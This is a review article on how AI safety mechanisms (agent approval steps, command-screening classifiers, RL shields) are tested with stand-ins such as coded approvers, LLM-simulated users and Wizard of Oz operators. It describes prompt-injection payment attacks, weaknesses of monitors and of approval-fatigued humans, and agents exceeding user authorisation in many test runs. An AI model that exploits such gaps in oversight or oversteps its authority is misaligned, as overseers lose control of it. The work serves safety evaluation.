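# Hand-Simulated Safety Mechanisms and the Validity of AI Safety Research Results

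## Safety mechanisms and what takes their place in experiments

A safety mechanism is a part that developers add to an AI system to prevent or catch harmful actions. It may be software that screens commands or a person who has to approve each payment. Many of these mechanisms are used with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by clicking, sending messages or running commands. Researchers who test a safety mechanism often replace one of its real components with a stand-in, such as a colleague at a keyboard, a script that holds the right answer, or a language model playing the user.

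In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard for web browsers operated by AI agents. Before the agent pays, sends or deletes anything, the browser displays a card with the true recipient and amount and waits for the user to approve or deny the action. On one test page, a button offers to pay $20, but the form behind it sends 2,000 to an attacker. No user took part in the experiment. Instead, a short rule in the test program denied every card that the browser had marked as high-risk. The browser marked a card this way if the user's typed instruction did not mention the recipient and amount. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval step and in none with the card.

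That zero depends on an approver who reads every warning and always acts on it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim that the card shows the user the right evidence, and they leave measuring how often people would use that evidence to a later study.

### Monitors, shields and overseers

A monitor is an automatic component that judges an AI system's behaviour and raises an alarm, but leaves the response to others. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has a similar component. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans the files, web pages and command output that the agent is about to read. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but blocks nothing.

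A shield removes or replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out, much as a lorry's speed limiter overrides the accelerator above a set speed. The idea comes from work on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. While learning, it will try some very bad actions, which is dangerous if it is flying a drone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed deriving a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and enforcing it while the agent learns.

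The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to compute a shield, using the example of a drone that moves between the cells of a grid in an unpredictable wind. The designer lists the cells that contain buildings as unsafe. An algorithm then adds every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a listed cell whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The shield permits only moves that keep the drone out of those cells however the wind blows. It can either replace an unsafe choice after the agent has made it or offer the agent only safe choices. Where absolute safety is not achievable, a probabilistic shield permits an action if the lowest achievable risk of disaster within a set number of steps stays below a threshold. Both versions need a model of the environment, and the guarantee holds only as far as that model is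 accurate.

A human overseer is a person who watches an AI system and can approve, block or correct its actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several roles an overseer can have: approving a plan, confirming a single transaction, watching a stream of activity, stepping in during execution, or inspecting the finished product. The role limits what the overseer can catch. Someone who approves a general plan, for example, can't notice a wrong account number in one of its steps. Some products combine roles. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks.

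Commercial products commonly ask users to approve an agent's individual actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this mechanism in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined, as of April 2026. They also describe its main weakness, approval fatigue. A single programming task can produce dozens of requests, and people start to click "approve" without reading them.

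### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any of these mechanisms separates harmful actions from harmless ones. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the mechanism detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. Many papers report the false-negative rate instead of the catch rate. This is the share of harmful actions that the mechanism misses, so a false-negative rate of 17% is a catch rate of 83%.

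Claude Code includes a two-stage classifier that checks risky commands and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary commands from employees. The first stage, a fast filter, caught about 93% of the 52 cases but raised false alarms on 8.5% of the ordinary commands, or about 850. The second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4%, or 40 commands, and the catch rate fell to 83%.

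A high catch rate means little by itself, since a mechanism that blocks every action also catches every harmful one. The rarity of harmful actions matters too. If one command in a thousand were harmful, then among 10,000 commands the classifier would catch about eight of the ten harmful ones and flag about 40 harmless ones, so five in six alarms would be false. Experiments rarely reproduce such proportions. In the browser test by Irshad and colleagues, 13 of the 24 scenarios were attacks. A coded approver applies its rule the same way however rare attacks are, but a person who sees one attack in a thousand requests may well have stopped checking them carefully by the time it appears.

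### Four kinds of stand-in

The oldest technique is to have a person do the system's work by hand. Psychologists used it in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral judgement. They told participants that an autonomous AI system was working through the same dilemmas. In fact, a confederate played prerecorded messages in a robotic voice and a fixed order. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this a Wizard of Oz study. Here the confederate replaced the AI itself. A safety mechanism is hand-simulated in the same sense if a researcher reads an agent's commands and presses "block" in place of the automatic monitor that the proposal calls for.

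A script can make the decision instead, and it usually has access to the correct answer, which no real component has. A stand-in that always gives the correct answer is an oracle. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used an oracle to test approval cards shown on a user's phone. Their script compares the whole card with the one the user's task should produce, and refuses if the two differ. They describe this approver as circular and better than any person, and treat its results as an upper bound. The equivalent for a monitor is to replace its verdict on each action with the correct label.

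A statistical model of human error takes such an oracle and adds mistakes at rates that the researcher chooses. One approver in the same study overlooks a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign with probability 0.2, and a plainly different web host with probability 0.05. A "careless" approver accepts 30% of requests unread. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models fatigue with a formula for the reliability r of a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests:

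r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but the chance of catching one falls to 80% at the 35th and to 20% from the 65th onward. Turan combined this formula with the risk scores that an automatic guard had assigned to 125 agent actions. Sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through, so more human review made the simulated system less safe. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed formula, and knows of no study that has measured such a fatigue curve for people who review the actions of AI agents.

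The fourth kind of stand-in is a language model playing a person. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. The agent may write to its user at any time, and a language model writes the replies. The model's instructions contain the user's true intention and a list of actions to refuse, so this simulated user is partly an oracle, because the model only words answers that the researchers have already decided. Turan instead left the judgement to the model. Three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 safe and the cautious one 45. It is not known how much human reviewers would disagree.

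### Why researchers use them

Cost is the most obvious reason to use language models instead of people to make approval decisions. Kodathala and colleagues obtained 6,120 such decisions from language models for $8.48. By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each contributed a single decision about a dangerous command.

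Scripts are also fast and behave identically on every run. Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials across nine approval designs and reused the same random numbers for each design, which made the comparisons far cleaner than they could be with a new group of people each time. Irshad and colleagues say they used a coded user for a similar reason, to isolate the effect of what the screen shows from differences between individuals.

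Some tests would put participants or their property at risk. A realistic trial of an approval step involves fraud, deleted files or stolen passwords, and a realistic trial of a drone's shield may involve a crash. Experiments with people can avoid the danger with some extra engineering. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous actions appeared only as text on the screen, and nothing harmful ran if a tester approved one.

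Finally, the component may not exist yet. Wang and colleagues found eight academic papers on mechanisms in which users label their data sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy, but no production system that offered the feature. Researchers who want to know how an agent would behave with such labels have to produce them some other way.

### Simulated environments and automatic graders

Simulated environments and automatic graders are easy to confuse with stand-ins for the safety mechanism. A simulated environment replaces the world in which the agent acts, and an automatic grader scores the record of a finished run. Zhang and colleagues used both, along with the simulated user. They built mock applications from 38 templates for the agents to work with. After each run, a separate language model judged whether the agent had exceeded its authority. A human annotator checked 100 of these runs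 and agreed with the model on 97.

If the grader makes a mistake, the researchers can score the run again, but if the simulated user gives an unrealistic reply, the agent does something it would not otherwise have done, and the researchers need a new run. One of the study's findings depends on the simulated user's replies. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But the simulated user was always available and was instructed to refuse every request on the forbidden list. A real user might be unavailable, or might be persuaded to approve such a request. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for studies with real people before anyone concludes that consulting the user causes the improvement.

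An experiment can use a real safety mechanism in an artificial environment. Irshad and colleagues served fake web pages from a local computer and had no user, but the browser and the code that built the card were working software.

### An approver that may or may not be a stand-in

Language models also approve actions in commercial products. In April 2026 OpenAI released a new mode for its programming agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this mode replaces the user's approval with review by a separate AI agent. Anthropic made its own classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026.

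This makes it harder to interpret an experiment in which Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description of its action, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software had built from the action itself. The experiment tests the same kind of mechanism that a product uses when a model approves its actions. If the user approves them instead, the models are stand-ins for the user, and Kodathala and colleagues say that their results are not evidence about people.

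Catch rates can differ greatly between people and a classifier standing in for them. In a study Anthropic reported, paid testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers on their own machines might be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Still, an experimenter who had used this classifier to simulate the user would have overstated the testers' catch rate more than sixfold.

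An experiment's approver may not match a product's even when both are language models. Kodathala and colleagues gave their models a general instruction to decide and state a reason. The classifier in Claude Code follows detailed rules about what counts as the user's consent, and it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. A general-purpose model with a researcher's prompt is still a stand-in for that classifier, though it resembles the classifier much more than it resembles a person.

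## Wizard of Oz studies and their inverse

Researchers in human-computer interaction have simulated unfinished machines by hand for more than fifty years and have written a good deal about what goes wrong. The method is named after the novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man operating machinery from behind a screen. The hidden operator in a study, called the wizard, may run all or part of the system.

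### Origins

Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, trace the method to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal tested a self-service machine for airline tickets. A human operator handled the machine's communication with the booking system. In 1975 Malhotra invited people to solve a management problem by typing questions in ordinary English to a "perfect" computer system, but the experimenter read the questions and wrote the answers. Few participants suspected this until they were told afterwards.

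The best-known early case is the "listening typewriter", which Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz built at IBM and described in 1983. Participants dictated into a microphone, and a typist in the next room typed what they said. The system replaced any word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of Xs and displayed the result on the participant's screen. Gould and colleagues wanted to know how much imperfection people would tolerate in automatic speech recognition, which did not yet work well enough to test. The typist's speed limited the simulation, so a partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, used machine shorthand to remove that limit. It also varied whether participants knew about the simulation.

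Kelley named the method the "OZ paradigm" in 1983, while developing CAL, a calendar program that would accept appointments typed in everyday English. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes six steps. The first was to interview 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars, and the second was to program the database functions. In the third, CAL had no language processing, so the experimenter simulated all of it. In the fourth, the sentences that participants had typed were used to build a crude language processor. In the fifth, 15 people used this version while the experimenter stepped in whenever it failed and extended its dictionaries after each session. In the last, six new participants used the program without the experimenter intervening.

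The first participant contributed 55 words to the dictionaries. The second used 40, of which 22 were new, and after about ten sessions there was little left to add. In the final test, CAL responded correctly to between 86% and 97% of requests, depending on how strictly one counts errors. Kelley based the assessment of CAL on this test alone. The sessions with a wizard supplied vocabulary and exposed failures, but their success rate would have partly measured the experimenter's performance. Good, Whiteside and colleagues applied the same procedure to an electronic mail system, again aiming to make the hidden operator unnecessary.

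### How a study runs

The researchers first decide which components the wizard will replace. They then write a protocol for what participants will hear and how the wizard should respond to likely requests, and rehearse it in pilot sessions. The wizard also needs a way to see what the participant does and a way to produce the system's output, such as a keyboard, a panel of prepared phrases or a remote control for a robot.

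Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, filmed their own sessions to show how this works in practice. They asked 21 people to give spoken commands to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher stood beside the participant and introduced five scenarios from a printed protocol. A second sat in the same room with a laptop and appeared to be observing, but was operating the robot. When a participant told it to move forward and clean, a synthetic voice announced that it would clean forward, and a few seconds later the robot left its dock. If a participant interrupted the robot to send it to another area, the protocol required the wizard to return it to its base first.

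Kelley put the experimenter in a separate room with a second terminal that copied the participant's keystrokes, so the experimenter could start preparing a reply before the participant finished typing. A few times, the experimenter used the terminal to unlock a participant's keyboard without being noticed. Participants knew that someone next door was monitoring the printout, but not that this person could answer in the program's place.

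People accept the illusion easily. None of Kelley's participants seriously doubted that a computer was acting alone, even when its replies contained spelling mistakes. Computer scientists are harder to fool. Pettersson and Wik mention an experiment by Munteanu and Boldea in which computer science students were very suspicious of the system. An anonymous draft, *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023), suggests checking belief by asking participants to rate how autonomous the system was. In a stricter version, each participant completes one block of trials with an openly human partner and one with the supposed AI, in an undisclosed order, and the wizard plays both. If the ratings do not differ, the illusion has probably failed.

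After the session, the researchers debrief participants by explaining the deception. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, who ran early studies of typed dialogue, did this after each session and encountered no anger. Pettersson and Wik add that people might react differently to a study that had put them in an uncomfortable situation. They also worry that small children may keep a false idea of what a computer can understand, even if their parents know the truth. A hand-simulated safety mechanism would also raise a privacy problem, because participants who thought software was screening their files would have to learn that a person had been reading them.

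Some Wizard of Oz studies don't deceive their participants. In 1993 Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander told participants that a person was playing Turvy, a software agent that learned repetitive tasks from its user. The participants still spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the researcher beside them, and referred to Turvy and the wizard as two separate beings.

### What goes wrong with the wizard

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed three professional designers of voice interfaces and 17 researchers about their experience with the method. The interviews date from 2014 or earlier, so they concern an older generation of speech technology. Nine of the 20 named delay as a problem. Seven said it was hard to hide the wizard, and seven said it was hard to keep the wizard's behaviour consistent. Only two mentioned the need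 to simulate the errors a real system would make.

The wizard needs time to understand a request, choose a response and enter it. In a 2006 study by Akers, brain researchers invented gestures for selecting nerve pathways on a screen. Some actions took more than a minute to simulate, which frustrated them. Delay can also change the behaviour that experimenters want to observe. Robins and colleagues found that children changed how long they drummed when a drumming robot answered late. Simulating a monitor by hand would create the same problem. A user who waits half a minute for each verdict has time to reread the command, and may catch mistakes they would miss with an instant monitor.

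Wizards also differ from one another, and the same wizard can behave differently over time. Lee, Mott and Lester gave their wizards the same training and written protocols and still saw different styles of interaction. Some researchers use several wizards so that one person's habits do not affect all the data. Others have the wizard follow a fixed procedure, as Maulsby and colleagues recommended, but a strict script can also limit what a study finds. In one study, a participant tried to use a time axis to move between pages. The wizard rejected the attempt because nobody had planned for it, so the designers lost the chance to learn whether the feature would have been useful.

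Fatigue makes consistency even harder. An experienced wizard told Pettersson and Wik that she could manage about three sessions a day when working alone. When a system takes speech and gestures at once, researchers sometimes assign a separate wizard to each, which reduces the strain but requires the wizards to perform equally well. If one is slower, participants may switch to the channel that works better.

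A wizard who knows the hypothesis can bias the result without intending to. Suppose an experiment compares a polite robot with a blunt one, and the wizard expects people to prefer the polite one. The wizard may answer a little faster in the polite condition or interpret unclear requests more generously. Maulsby and colleagues advise designers to play the wizard themselves because they learn so much from it. This is good advice for improving a design but not for measuring an effect, because the designer always knows what the experiment is supposed to show.

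The most serious problem for safety research is that the human wizard may show competence that no machine would have. Human listeners understand mumbled or badly phrased speech that a speech recogniser could not, and they can't easily stop understanding it. In an early trial of Ozlab, the simulation software developed at Pettersson and Wik's university, a teacher acting as the wizard began talking to the participant far too much like a human. The team later cut the sound from the test room and let the wizard see only the participant's mouse movements, which is all a real program would have received. Even with such limits, the experimenter has to guess how capable the future system will be. Reviewers of a 1997 book on simulated telephone dialogues objected that many of its findings about how people talk to computers might depend on which computer the researchers had chosen to imitate.

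### Riek's review of robot studies

Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, counted how often researchers dealt with these problems in 54 human-robot interaction experiments published from 2001 to 2011 in the field's main venues. The wizard handled speech in 72.2% of the experiments and non-verbal behaviour in 48.1%.

Of the studies, 90.7% constrained what the wizard could produce, for example by supplying a fixed set of phrases, but only 11% constrained what the wizard could recognise. Most of these robots therefore had a limited repertoire but understood their surroundings as well as a human does. Similarly, a researcher who plays an automatic monitor and can only press "allow" or "block" still reads each command with an expert's knowledge, and the catch rate depends on that knowledge.

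Only two of the 54 studies (3.7%) reported measuring wizard error. Readers of the other papers cannot tell how often the wizard made mistakes, or whether mistakes were more common in one condition than in another. About three studies (5.4%) reported training the wizard beforehand, though others may have done so without reporting it, and 24.1% reported using the method iteratively, as Kelley had. Riek proposed reporting guidelines in response.

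### Mistakes on purpose

A wizard who performs too well can be told to make mistakes. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, built a web interface for this purpose. It is meant for studies of products that rely on machine learning, such as a kitchen worktop that recognises ingredients. For each correct answer, the wizard can choose among four kinds of error:

- a segmentation error, in which the system picks out the wrong part of the scene, such as a face in the background;
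- a similarity error, such as mistaking sugar for salt;
- a wild error, such as mistaking sugar for a carrot;
- a no-recognition error, in which the system gives no answer.

The wizard also sets a target accuracy, and the screen displays the running score.

Jansen and Colombo tried the interface on ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in at least one project. The students watched a video of 12 ingredients being added to bowls and played the part of the recognition system. Their target accuracy was 50% in the first round and 70% in the second, and they averaged 59% and 69%. They were reluctant to make errors at first, and the errors they made were the kind people make. They mostly chose similarity errors and hardly ever wild ones, because sending an unrelated answer felt unnatural. They mislabeled coconut oil, which some of them did not know well, in 85% of cases, compared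 with an average of 31.8% for the other ingredients. They also gave correct answers higher confidence scores, although a trained model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

Ten students from one faculty are a small sample, and no real user was present. But these wizards had experience with machine learning, explicit instructions to make errors and a tool that listed the options, and they still did not behave like a model. Jansen and Colombo propose having the wizard enter only the correct answer and the software insert a set number of errors at random.

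Random errors reproduce a real classifier's error rate, but not necessarily its pattern of errors. A real classifier tends to fail on particular kinds of input, and an attacker who knows which kinds will use them repeatedly. The method also requires a wizard who can recognise the correct answer, which is easy with a bowl of flour but much harder with a long computer command that may or may not be harmful.

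### Simulating the person instead

Safety researchers more often have a working system and no people to test it with. Roboticists had the same problem, and *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009) defended their usual solution, simulating the human. It gives the example of an engineer testing how reliably a robot hand can grip. Thousands of handshakes with volunteers would be expensive, and an early version of the hand might break bones. Ethical review could take two or three times as long as a development cycle. Yet referees who readily accepted a hidden operator controlling a robot would treat a simplified model of the human hand as a weakness.

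Their framework starts from one equation:

b = f(r, h, e)

Here b is the behaviour of the whole system, r the robots, h the humans and e the environment. In a Wizard of Oz study the experimenter controls the robot, so the study shows how people behave, f(h, e). In an Oz of Wizard study the experimenter controls the human's part, so it shows how the robot behaves, f(r, e).

Both simplifications assume that the environment affects the robot and the human independently. That assumption can easily fail in a safety experiment. A deceptive web page like the one in the browser test by Irshad and colleagues can mislead both the agent and the person who is supposed to catch the agent's mistake, but it can't affect a coded rule that doesn't take the page as input.

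Steinfeld and colleagues distinguish six combinations of real and simulated parts. In the names of these combinations, "Wizard" means the machine and "Oz" the human.

| Combination | The machine | The human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | Simulated, usually by an experimenter | Real and measured | People follow a robot's request to throw away expensive textbooks |
| Oz of Wizard | Real and measured | Simulated | A vision system tracks human poses using a simplified model of the body |
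| Oz with Wizard | Real and measured | Present, but not measured closely | A home robot moves mugs at an open house and fails in about 20 of 220 attempts |
| Wizard with Oz | Partly simulated, or not measured closely | Real and measured | 24 people steer a simulated robot with different compass displays |
| Wizard and Oz | Real and measured | Real and measured | Eleven teams use robots in a search-and-rescue competition |
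| Wizard nor Oz | Simulated | Simulated | A computer model predicts how well a collision-warning system would work |

They prefer Wizard and Oz, ideally in the field, and consider Wizard nor Oz the least desirable. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. For example, they classify as Oz with Wizard an experiment in which a program learned pronouns from transcripts of parents talking to children, although no person took part in the experiment itself.

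### When a simplified human is acceptable

Steinfeld and colleagues accept simplified human models only when the experiment would put participants at high risk or using participants is logistically infeasible, and when precise models of the relevant human behaviour are unavailable or hard to obtain. Otherwise, researchers should find a better model or bring in real people.

As an exception, a team may use a simplified model of the human while it is still developing a system, but Steinfeld and colleagues recommend publishing such results only to show that the system deserves a more precise model or a test with participants. They also ask the team to state its assumptions clearly and explain how later work could overcome the limitations.

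Some referees find Oz of Wizard studies too risky. In reply, they argue that assuming people will behave according to a simple model, as these studies do, is no riskier than assuming that researchers can predict what future technology will do, as Wizard of Oz studies do. They conclude that a field that accepts one kind of study should accept the other.

They offer no data for this comparison, which shows at most that the two methods deserve equal treatment. Since wizards often have abilities that no machine would have, equal treatment might mean trusting both less. Researchers also have less need to guess about people, who are available to test now, than about a machine that does not exist. A wrong guess about people can be far off, as the gap between Anthropic's classifier and its paid testers showed. Their argument is more convincing where the human's part is simple and physical, like a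 handshake, than where the human's judgement is the safeguard.

### Three safety experiments in the framework

The browser test by Irshad and colleagues is an Oz of Wizard study because its software works and its user is simulated in code. It does not clearly meet the conditions for using a simplified human, because approval decisions can be tested safely and practically on people, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The exception for early work fits better, since Irshad and colleagues leave the behaviour of real users to a later study.

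Anthropic's study is closest to Wizard with Oz. It used real testers and mainly measured their decisions, but the danger was staged. As with the robot studies in this category, the doubt is about the setting.

Turan's calculation about tired reviewers comes close to Wizard nor Oz, since a formula replaced the reviewer and a fixed list of actions replaced an agent at work. The collision-warning model that Steinfeld and colleagues praise in this category used published data on drivers' reaction times and braking, and traffic speeds from a local authority. Turan had no such measurements, so the calculation, unlike the collision model, cannot predict how a real system would perform.

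The framework treats the machine as a single thing, but a safety experiment usually contains both an agent and a mechanism that restrains it. Splitting r into an agent a and a mechanism m gives b = f(a, m, h, e), in which any of the four parts may be real or simulated. A researcher who blocks a real agent's commands by hand simulates m, and people who play AI debaters simulate a. Both experiments look like Wizard of Oz studies, but the first leaves the mechanism untested and the second leaves the agent untested.

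### Language models as wizards

A language model can now play the wizard. It answers within seconds, does not tire, and can hold hundreds of conversations at once. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in this role in *On LLM Wizards*. They wanted to study how people would react to a specialised chatbot before anyone built it. The chatbot would encourage environmentally friendly choices, such as buying an electric car.

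Fang and colleagues first had GPT-4 play both sides to avoid exposing people to harmful messages. Steinfeld and colleagues' term for this kind of setup is "Wizard nor Oz". This stage produced 131 conversations of 25 messages each, which Fang and colleagues scored automatically for toxicity, sentiment, repetition and readability. The wizard's messages were almost never toxic, but they became more repetitive as a conversation went on. The average similarity in meaning between successive wizard messages, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.53 in the first part of a conversation to 0.66 in the last. Raising a setting that makes the model's output more random reduced the repetition, but at the highest level the messages became hard to read.

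Fang and colleagues then chose the settings that had worked best and recruited 56 people to chat with the wizard, which was named Jamie and did not disclose that it was a bot. Participants rated the quality of the conversation 4.42 out of 5, but many guessed that Jamie was a bot because it typed too fast for a human. A language model that plays a person may therefore need artificial delays to be believable. In earlier studies, the wizards were humans who typed too slowly for a machine.

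Using a language model as the wizard does not solve the problem of competence, because GPT-4 has its own strengths and faults, which need not match those of the system it imitates. Fang and colleagues accept this. They see the wizard as a way to draw out people's reactions, not as an early version of the chatbot. A safety researcher who prompts a general-purpose model to play a monitor that does not yet exist can learn how users respond to its warnings, but the model's catch rate would be weak evidence of the monitor's.

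Fang and colleagues also compared simulated and real participants directly, using 25 conversations from each stage with the same settings. The wizard repeated itself less with people. The average similarity of its successive messages was 0.48 with people and 0.57 with a simulated partner. Two experts who read all 50 conversations found other faults in those with people. When participants said they did not want an electric car, the wizard kept pushing politely and never suggested a compromise such as leasing one. It assumed that people could charge a car at home overnight, and it showed little sympathy when they said they could not afford one. The automatic scores from the first stage had not revealed these faults.

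## How often safety mechanisms are tested with stand-ins

There is no reliable figure for how often researchers test safety mechanisms with stand-ins. The available counts are of related things, such as how many papers on explainable AI include a study with people, or how many AI products ask a user for approval. None covers monitors, shields and overseers together, and the counts are too different to combine into an estimate.

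### Explainable AI and the choice of denominator

Explainable AI is research on making a model's decisions understandable to people. A method can only be shown to do this by testing it on people, and Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers do so in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase that suggested human evaluation, such as "user feedback" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the rest.

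The same 128 papers can support very different headlines:

| Denominator | Papers | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| All explainable AI papers in the search | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Papers with a phrase suggesting human evaluation | 253 | 51% |
| The same papers without the 16 off-topic ones | 237 | 54% |

The paper takes its title from the 0.7%, but that figure is a minimum. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers for human studies and counted the other 18,001 as having none. The search required a word like "human" or "user" right before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms included neither "study" nor "participant", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched.

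Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share from 0.7% to only 7%. Some earlier surveys they cite suggest the error could be larger. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated a method with real users. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, so presumably the other eight, or 32%, had some. But Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. These surveys covered different papers and years, but much of the gap between 0.7% and 20% is probably due to the search terms.

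The 51% is likely too high an estimate for the whole field, because it describes papers selected for mentioning human evaluation. Even so, 109 of them included no human evaluation. Some of these compared a method's output with existing human-written labels, and others used human data only to train the model. Some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

The 128 positive cases also vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In some, the evaluation amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether participants found the method explainable.

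### Working systems and blindfolded users

A more informative denominator is the number of systems that researchers could have tested with people. Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024) approximated this number in *Reporting Risks in AI-Based Assistive Technology Research*. They identified 648 papers from 2017 to 2022 on AI tools for people with visual impairments and read a random sample of 100. Of these, 85 included a working demonstration or examples of the system's behaviour, but only 27 of the 85 (32%) included a human study evaluating the system.

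Only 16 of the 85 studies included anyone with sight loss, even though Ahmadi and colleagues counted any study with at least one blind participant. Some of the others used sighted people wearing blindfolds, which Ahmadi and colleagues consider a poor stand-in. A blindfold imitates only one kind of vision loss, and someone who wears one for an hour has not lived with the condition.

The same problem can arise in studies of human overseers. Researchers might ask their colleagues to approve an agent's payments, but colleagues who know about the attack may be far more careful than the product's customers. A count that recorded only whether people took part would not distinguish between the two groups.

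### Safety evaluations of generative AI

Reviews of generative AI have counted evaluations instead of papers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides them into three layers. Capability evaluations examine the model and its outputs, human-interaction evaluations examine effects on its users, and systemic evaluations examine effects on society, the economy or the environment. It covers every evaluation its contributors knew of up to October 2023. According to Google DeepMind (2023), 85.6% of these evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

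Such a list depends on what its contributors happen to know. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, using academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents, and also invited submissions from other researchers. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published from 2018 to 2023, and again few dealt with human interaction. Both reviews predate the wide use of AI agents, so they are a poor guide to how researchers test approval steps today.

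The 9.1% is also not the share of evaluations that involved people. Many capability evaluations use people to grade a model's answers or to try to provoke harmful ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google asking experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. The experts were not part of the system Google was testing. According to the paper, most safety evaluations that involve people use them this way.

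An evaluation can test "human interaction" without a human participant. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls an evaluation interactive if it follows an exchange over several turns or measures the effect on users over time. This definition excludes a study in which people rate single replies but can include an automated test with a realistic simulated user.

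Whether an experiment counts as using a stand-in depends on the role people play in it. Suppose 50 people label an agent's commands as harmful or harmless, and a script then uses the labels to approve or block each command. The overseer in this experiment is simulated, even though 50 people took part.

### Human approval in products and in research

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production systems (71%) relied on users to approve an agent's actions, but only five of the 59 academic papers they reviewed covered user approval. Their sample left out defences with no human involvement, so the proportion among all papers on agent security is probably lower.

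*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), a survey of 50 systems for building and running AI agents, found a similar pattern. It recorded human approval at level 1 or above on its scale in 37 of 38 systems in practical use and in five of 12 research systems. Two of the research systems reached level 3 for human approval, and six reached it for rollback (undoing what an agent has done). The two surveys covered different systems and used different criteria, which may explain why this one found approval in 97% of products and the other in 71%.

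Developers also rely on people in other ways. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Agents have become more capable since then, so the first figure in particular may be out of date.

None of these surveys counted how researchers test the approver. Wang and colleagues write that security research "routinely assumes a 'perfect user'" who reads every warning and never clicks "allow" out of fatigue, but they give no number. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) similarly says that empirical work on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies with artificial tasks. Both claims are informed impressions that a count could test.

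### Why searching abstracts gives the wrong number

Searching abstracts for terms such as "simulated user" or "Wizard of Oz" would be the easiest way to count stand-ins, but it would probably miss many papers, judging by experience with counting human participants.

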